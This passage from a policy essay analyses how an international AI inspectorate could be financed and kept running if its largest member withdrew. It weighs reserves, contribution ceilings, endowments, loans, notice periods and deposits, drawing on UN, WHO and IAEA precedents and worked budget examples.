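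Smaller groups can also act faster. Ho and colleagues think that countries with advanced AI, or allies with relevant expertise, might have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that such groups can have a harder time bringing in others later. About half of the states that leave an organization eventually return, which is possible only if it still exists.

Each view seems right about a different kind of agency. A panel or standards body is worth having without the United States, because much of its work does not depend on American consent. A full-sized inspectorate is not worth having without it, because its members would mainly be paying to watch the countries least likely to build the most dangerous systems. A small inspectorate might still be worthwhile if it used the time to develop its methods in the data centres it could enter. The IAEA also started small. Its first rules covered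 only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not agree on a model for full inspections until more than a decade after its founding.

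## Provisions that could keep an AI agency running

The cost of an exit to the remaining members depends mainly on the share of the budget the departing member paid. If that share was *s*, the others' contributions must rise by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep the budget the same. If the annual budget is *B*, a reserve *R* that the organization is free to spend covers the gap for *R*/(*sB*) years.

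| Share the leaver paid | Rise in the others' bills | How long a reserve of half a year's budget lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5 years |
| 22% | 28% | 2.3 years |
| 40% | 67% | 1.25 years |

The remaining members' contributions always have to rise by a larger percentage than the lost share of the budget, because those members were paying only the rest of it. The increase also grows faster than the lost share, and the IBI's remaining members faced a tenfold increase. A reserve of half a year's budget would have lasted the IBI less than seven months.

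In practice an organization would also cut its spending and ask its other members for more. If it cuts a fraction *c* of the old budget and the other members raise their payments by a fraction *d*, the reserve has to cover only *s* − *c* − *d*(1 − *s*) of the old budget each year. When that figure reaches zero, the organization no longer needs the reserve.

### One exit, year by year

Suppose an AI inspectorate spends $100 million a year and has $50 million in reserve. Its largest member owes $22 million of the yearly budget, and the other members owe $78 million. On 1 January the largest member gives a year's notice and immediately stops paying, as the United States did at the WHO. The table is in millions of dollars and ignores inflation.

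| Year | Spending | Dues from the other members | Taken from the reserve | Reserve at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (notice year) | 96 | 78 | 18 | 32 |
| 2 | 92 | 83 | 9 | 23 |
| 3 | 90 | 87 | 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |

In the first year, the other members pay no more than before, because the departing country is still a member and the agency is still billing it. The agency saves $4 million by leaving posts empty and covers the rest of the shortfall from its reserve. The other members then raise their dues in three steps while the agency shrinks. By the fourth year, the agency spends 10% less than before the exit, and the remaining members pay 15% more.

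The reserve is now too small to cover a second exit. To rebuild it to half of the new budget within five years, the members would have to pay another $5 million a year, which would put their dues 22% above their original level.

The same plan fails if the departing member had paid 40% of the budget. The agency would use up $36 million of its reserve in the first year and run out of money around the middle of the second. A reserve like the UN's Working Capital Fund, which is about 7% of a year's budget, would also be too small. Even if the departing member had paid only 22%, the agency would have to cut 15% of its spending in the first year, before the other members had agreed to pay anything extra.

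### A ceiling on the largest share

The most direct protection is a ceiling on the share any one member pays. The UN has had one since its first session. A delegate recalled in a 1972 United Nations budget debate that the first scale of assessments would have charged the United States, the largest payer, 49.89%, and that the ceiling was a compromise to overcome American opposition. The American share fell to about 40%, then to one-third from 1954, as a U.S. Department of State position paper records, and later to 25% and 22%.

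In October 1985 Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, gave the General Assembly a different reason for a ceiling, saying that a lower one would make the UN "less dependent on contributions from any single member State". He said other members would have to pay somewhat more and that Sweden was ready to discuss it. Most accounts, including Deen (2018), *Is it Time to End Cheque Book Diplomacy at the UN?*, say he proposed a limit of 10%, while Inter Press Service's *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations* gives 10 to 12%. His prepared text, Palme (1985), *Statement by Prime Minister Olof Palme of Sweden*, contains no figure. But 10% was already under discussion. Anwarul Chowdhury, a Bangladeshi diplomat, told Deen that he had argued for it publicly that year. US Secretary of State George Shultz rejected the idea out of hand.

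A 10% ceiling would be expensive for most members of an AI agency that otherwise copied the UN's scale. On a budget of $100 million, the United States would owe $22 million, China $20 million and everyone else $58 million. With the ceiling, the two largest would pay $10 million each and the rest would pay $80 million, or 38% more. Without it, an American exit would raise the others' bills by 28%, so most members would be accepting a certain increase to avoid a smaller one that might never happen.

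The ceiling makes more sense as insurance against losing both powers. Without it, losing both would raise the other members' bills by 72%. The ceiling would mean they were already paying about half of that increase before the powers left or stopped paying. It would also reduce each power's leverage.

If the others refused to pay more, a 10% ceiling would limit the agency's size. Their $58 million would have to cover 80% of the budget, which could then be only $72.5 million. A ceiling of about 15% looks more practical. The others would pay 21% more from the start, and a later exit by either power would raise the remaining members' bills by 18%. Bite records similar suggestions for the UN in the 1990s, including one of 15–20% from a commission whose members the President and Congress had appointed.

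A ceiling also makes other members pay more than their wealth would justify. In 1997 Japan, with about 17% of the world economy, objected to a plan to charge it more than 20% of the UN's budget (United Nations, 1997). The delegate who recalled the 1946 compromise called the ceiling the "very negation" of charging members by their capacity to pay.

An agency could reduce this resentment by setting the ceiling at the start, before members have old bills to compare with new ones. The UN's reduction of its ceiling to 25% was relatively painless because East and West Germany joined in 1973 and their dues made up the difference. James Paul, a former director of Global Policy Forum, told Deen that an existing organization could phase in a lower ceiling over ten years and offer the other members a fairer share of senior posts.

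Another objection is that a power will care less about an agency if it pays less toward it. American officials in the 1990s showed little enthusiasm for paying a smaller share of the UN's budget, according to Bite, because it would mean less influence and might look like a weaker commitment to the UN. US behavior at the International Maritime Organization suggests that this worry is exaggerated. The United States pays only a small share of the organization's dues, yet it fought hard over the 2025 shipping plan because the decision affected its economy, as a decision about AI companies would.

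### Saving before the exit

During its first five years, the inspectorate could fill its $50 million reserve by charging every member 10% extra. The largest member would pay $11 million of this, helping to insure the others against its own departure.

The UN's experience shows why the rules should set a reserve as a percentage of the budget. In 1981 the General Assembly raised the Working Capital Fund from $40 million to $100 million, although the United States voted against the increase. In 1992 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked to raise it to $250 million, then about a quarter of members' yearly dues. The fund eventually reached $250 million, but by then the budget had grown and that amount covered a smaller share of it.

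A reserve also tends to run out before a member leaves. The UN used its reserve fund to cover late payments, and by 1995 the fund had been empty for years. Bite reports that governments stopped donating to a second reserve, the Special Account, because they felt they were subsidizing the American shortfall. An AI agency could avoid this by keeping a small fund for late payments and a larger one that it may use only after a member gives notice of withdrawal or has paid nothing for a year.

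Members should have to fill the larger fund through their dues, because gifts can shrink at the same time as other income. Think Global Health reported that support for the WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies had fallen by more than 30% by December 2025, in the year the organization lost its largest funder.

**Unspent money.** The simplest way to build a reserve is to let the agency keep what it doesn't spend. The IPCC can do this, but the UN mostly cannot, even after resolution 80/270. However, managers can build up savings by leaving work undone, and members lose a chance to decide what the money is for. It would help to let the agency keep unspent money only until its reserve reached half a year's budget, and have it return anything above that.

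**An endowment.** Unlike a reserve, an endowment need never run out, because the organization spends only the income. Covering a gap of *sB* a year at a rate of return *r* takes an endowment of *sB*/*r*. At 4%, the inspectorate would need $550 million to permanently replace its largest member's contributions, eleven times the reserve in the example, and $2.5 billion to replace all members' contributions.

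The WHO's Director-General has considered a $50 billion endowment, which might yield $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion a year, according to Devex's *WHO chief eyes idea of a $50B endowment fund*. That income would roughly match the WHO's yearly base budget, but the organization has had trouble raising far smaller sums than the endowment would need. In 1992, UN members discussed a Peace Endowment Fund with a target of almost one year's regular budget. One delegation thought the target "perhaps overambitious" and worried that the gifts might compromise the organization, according to a United Nations record. With a 4% return, the fund would have covered about two weeks of that budget each year.

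The UN University, a research body based in Tokyo, is funded partly by an endowment. The United States put it on its list of 66 bodies to leave, but the university has no member states, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out, so the United States had no membership to give up. This arrangement could suit an AI research institute or scientific panel, but not an inspectorate, which needs governments to accept obligations.

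**Paying several years ahead.** Members could instead pay for, say, three years at a time. A member's exit would then do no financial harm until the third year ran out. But each government would have to fit three years' dues into its first budget, and Congress has resisted much smaller changes. The United States once paid the UN in quarterly instalments, and Bite explains that returning to them would have meant paying three-quarters of a year's dues one fiscal year earlier. Spending would have risen only once, but Congress was still likely to be very reluctant.

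A promise to pay over several years is easier to get but worth much less, because a government can cancel it, as the United States did with its pledges to the Green Climate Fund.

### Finding money afterwards

**Borrowing.** A loan would let the agency spread a sudden loss over many years. If the inspectorate borrowed the $44 million that its largest member would have paid over two years, and repaid it over ten years at 5% interest, the repayments would cost about $5.7 million a year. That would add 7% to the other members' dues, and they would still have to close the gap in the yearly budget.

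The UN may not borrow from banks. In 1992 Boutros-Ghali proposed allowing it to borrow from them, and from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. A group led by the bankers Paul Volcker and Shijuro Ogata advised against this the next year, and according to UN records at least one delegation "fully supported" that advice. Their caution is understandable, because a loan to an organization with no income of its own is in effect a loan to its members. When the UN issued bonds in the 1960s, some governments refused to pay their share of the cost. A lender would want to know that the remaining members had agreed to repay, so an AI agency's treaty should include that commitment and limit borrowing to perhaps half of a year's dues.

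**Standby pledges** are promises by some members to lend the agency money if another member fails to pay. If ten of the inspectorate's members each pledged $2.2 million, the loans would cover the largest member's dues for a year. Development banks such as the World Bank use a version of this, in which members pay in only part of their capital and promise to supply the rest if the bank cannot pay its creditors.

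In the late 1990s the UN considered a revolving credit fund, which Sweden's foreign minister also suggested as an emergency step. Willing members would put money in, and the UN would draw on it when others paid late. The late payers would cover the lost interest, and the lenders would get their money back once the UN's finances had recovered (United Nations (1998)).

This works if the member eventually pays. A member that leaves will probably pay neither the interest nor the original sum, so the lenders would not get their money back. The lenders also have to trust each other, since any of them could decide in a crisis that keeping its promise is no longer in its interest. The agency would be safer if they deposited the money in advance, though the pledge would then be much like an ordinary reserve.

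**Automatic reapportionment.** The treaty could divide a departed member's share of the budget among the others without a new vote. A government that didn't want to pay more would then have to object to a rule it had already accepted, rather than decline a new request. The rule should also apply to a member that stays but pays nothing for two years, as the United States did at UNESCO after 2011.

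Governments are hostile to reapportionment, in which other members pay more to cover one member's shortfall. When the United States cut its UN payments in 1986, the twelve members of the European Community were paying 30% of the budget. They said they would not raise their shares to make up for the cut, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No more \`benign neglect'*. The WHO's "78% model" of 2025 also avoided reapportionment.

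Raising every remaining member's dues could also set off a chain of departures, because the increase would come just when a powerful state's exit had made leaving easier to imagine. A gentler rule would let dues rise automatically by up to 5% a year for three years and require a vote for anything more. The automatic increases could total almost 16%, about as much extra as members pay by the fourth year of the example.

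(Certification fees, levies and private gifts could also bring in money. Bite lists old proposals for UN taxes on arms sales and air travel, which governments disliked partly because they would have made the UN less dependent on them.)

### What the dues should pay for

An agency can also protect its most important work by paying for it only from assessed dues. An AI inspectorate might use dues to fund inspectors, a channel for reporting serious incidents and secure data storage, and leave training courses and research grants to voluntary donors. If a donor stopped giving, the agency would lose a course but could still pay its inspectors.

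The WHO has been trying to move in this direction. In 2021 its members' dues covered only 12% of its funding, according to Hanan Balkhy, its regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean. Its members approved a 20% rise in dues in 2025, their second in a row (WHO 2025). Director-General Tedros told them in February 2026 that without the increase the organization would have been "in a far worse situation", UN News reported.

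Governments can stop making voluntary contributions for reasons unrelated to an organization's work. According to Global Policy Forum, the United States gave the UN Population Fund nothing for fiscal year 1999 and $25 million the year after.

Governments can withhold assessed dues too, but the agency can count unpaid dues as a debt. Governments also dislike higher dues, so they may define the core work that dues fund too narrowly, leaving out necessary tasks.

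### Making it harder to leave without paying

Most international organizations require six months' to a year's notice of withdrawal, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. A longer period, like the ILO's two years, gives the remaining members more time to change the budget and to bargain with the departing state, as members of the Universal Postal Union did.

A long notice period also makes it more likely that the government will change before the exit takes effect, as happened after the United States first gave notice to the WHO. A four-year notice period would always include an American presidential election, though few governments would agree to one that long.

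The treaty should state that a member that leaves still owes its dues for the whole notice period. It should also specify which years count, which the American terms for joining the WHO did not do.

Collecting the money in advance would work better than pursuing a former member for it. Each member could deposit one year's dues when it joined and get them back only if it left with its bills paid. In the example, the largest member's $22 million deposit would have covered the whole notice year and left the reserve untouched. UNESCO has done something similar on a small scale, using the advances that its two departing members had paid into its Working Capital Fund.

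The main objection is that such terms would keep countries out. Congress, for example, agreed to join the WHO in 1948 only after reserving a right to leave. A deposit would also double a member's first-year costs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement, but this is weak evidence about countries that looked at the rules and never joined.

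Penalties have also been weak when organizations tried to use them. The communist states that returned to the WHO in the 1950s paid 5% of the contributions they had missed. An organization usually badly wants a returning member back, which makes it hard to insist on full payment. A year's deposit is therefore more useful than a larger debt that everyone expects to be forgiven, because the organization already holds the money.

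**Benefits for members only.** A government thinks harder about leaving if it would lose something it uses. Argentina, for example, left the WHO but kept its access to PAHO's cheaper vaccines. An AI agency could offer members' companies a certificate that every other member accepts, so those companies would not have to repeat tests in each country.

This would have the least effect on the United States, which has a large market of its own and could press other governments to admit its products anyway. The agency can reserve commercial advantages for members, but it should share urgent safety warnings with nonmembers too. If it discovered that a widely used model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be reckless not to warn the country where the developer was based, even if that country was not a member.

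### Protecting access as well as money

An inspectorate needs access to data centres as well as money to pay its staff. Most of these provisions, including a ceiling, a reserve, an endowment, a loan, a standby pledge and reapportionment, only replace money. The inspectorate in the example could balance its budget by the fourth year and still have no access to its former member's data centres, having lost it in the second.

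A long notice period could help if the departing country had to keep admitting inspectors, as well as paying, until the period ended. The agency would have time to finish its current checks, and the country could stop them only by openly breaking the treaty. The treaty could also let the agency keep the records and test results it already had. None of this would restrain a government willing to break its word, as Russia showed when it stopped nuclear inspections while still a party to New START.

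Benefits for members protect access more directly because they give companies their own reason to cooperate. An American developer that wanted to sell in forty member countries with a single certificate might agree by contract to inspections, even after the United States had left the agency. The US government could forbid this, but doing so would harm an American company.

Paying for core work from dues also helps, though less. If the agency employs its own experts, it will not lose them the way the IPCC lost the staff NASA had supplied. If it owns computers in several countries, it can keep testing any models it can still obtain.

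### Independence and accountability

The strongest argument against these protections is that an agency that can survive without its largest funder can also ignore it, and the fear of losing money is one of the few things that makes international organizations economize. Shultz complained of "taxation without representation" at the UN in 1986, and The Heritage Foundation's *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments* likewise blames wasteful spending on the gap between what countries pay and how much voting power they have.

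However, financial pressure is a crude way of getting accountability. For 2026, Congress held back 10% of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reported that they were taking steps such as publishing more audits and protecting whistleblowers better. It also told the State Department to get written agreements giving American auditors access to financial data. By June, the department had not signed one with any UN body, according to the Congressional Research Service.

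Funders can use the same pressure to change an organization's findings. Kul Gautam, a former deputy head of UNICEF, told Deen that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had to change a report on attacks that harmed children in Yemen because Saudi Arabia threatened to withhold funding from the UN. An AI inspectorate would face this danger constantly, since its largest funder would probably also be home to the companies it inspected. If the agency reported that a leading American model had failed a safety test, it could lose 22% of its income.

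So the agency should be accountable to its funders for its spending but not for its findings. Its treaty could require an outside auditor, published accounts and a fixed term for its director, and forbid members from delaying or editing inspection reports. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also recommend regular reviews in which all members can raise complaints, so that an organization does not just give in to whichever member is threatening to leave.

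The agency could require two majorities to pass its budget, one of its members and one weighted by what they pay. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, uses such a rule when its council cannot agree, with both thresholds at 60%. With the same thresholds and the UN's scale of contributions, the United States, at 22%, and China, at 20%, could block a budget together, but neither could block it alone.

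If an endowment covered all of the agency's costs, the agency would never need to persuade governments that its work was worth the money, and a badly run one could carry on indefinitely. A reserve of half a year's budget would cover the shortfall for about two years after the departure of a member that pays 22% of the budget. In that time the agency has to cut its costs or convince the remaining members to pay more, and they can still refuse if they think it has done its job badly.
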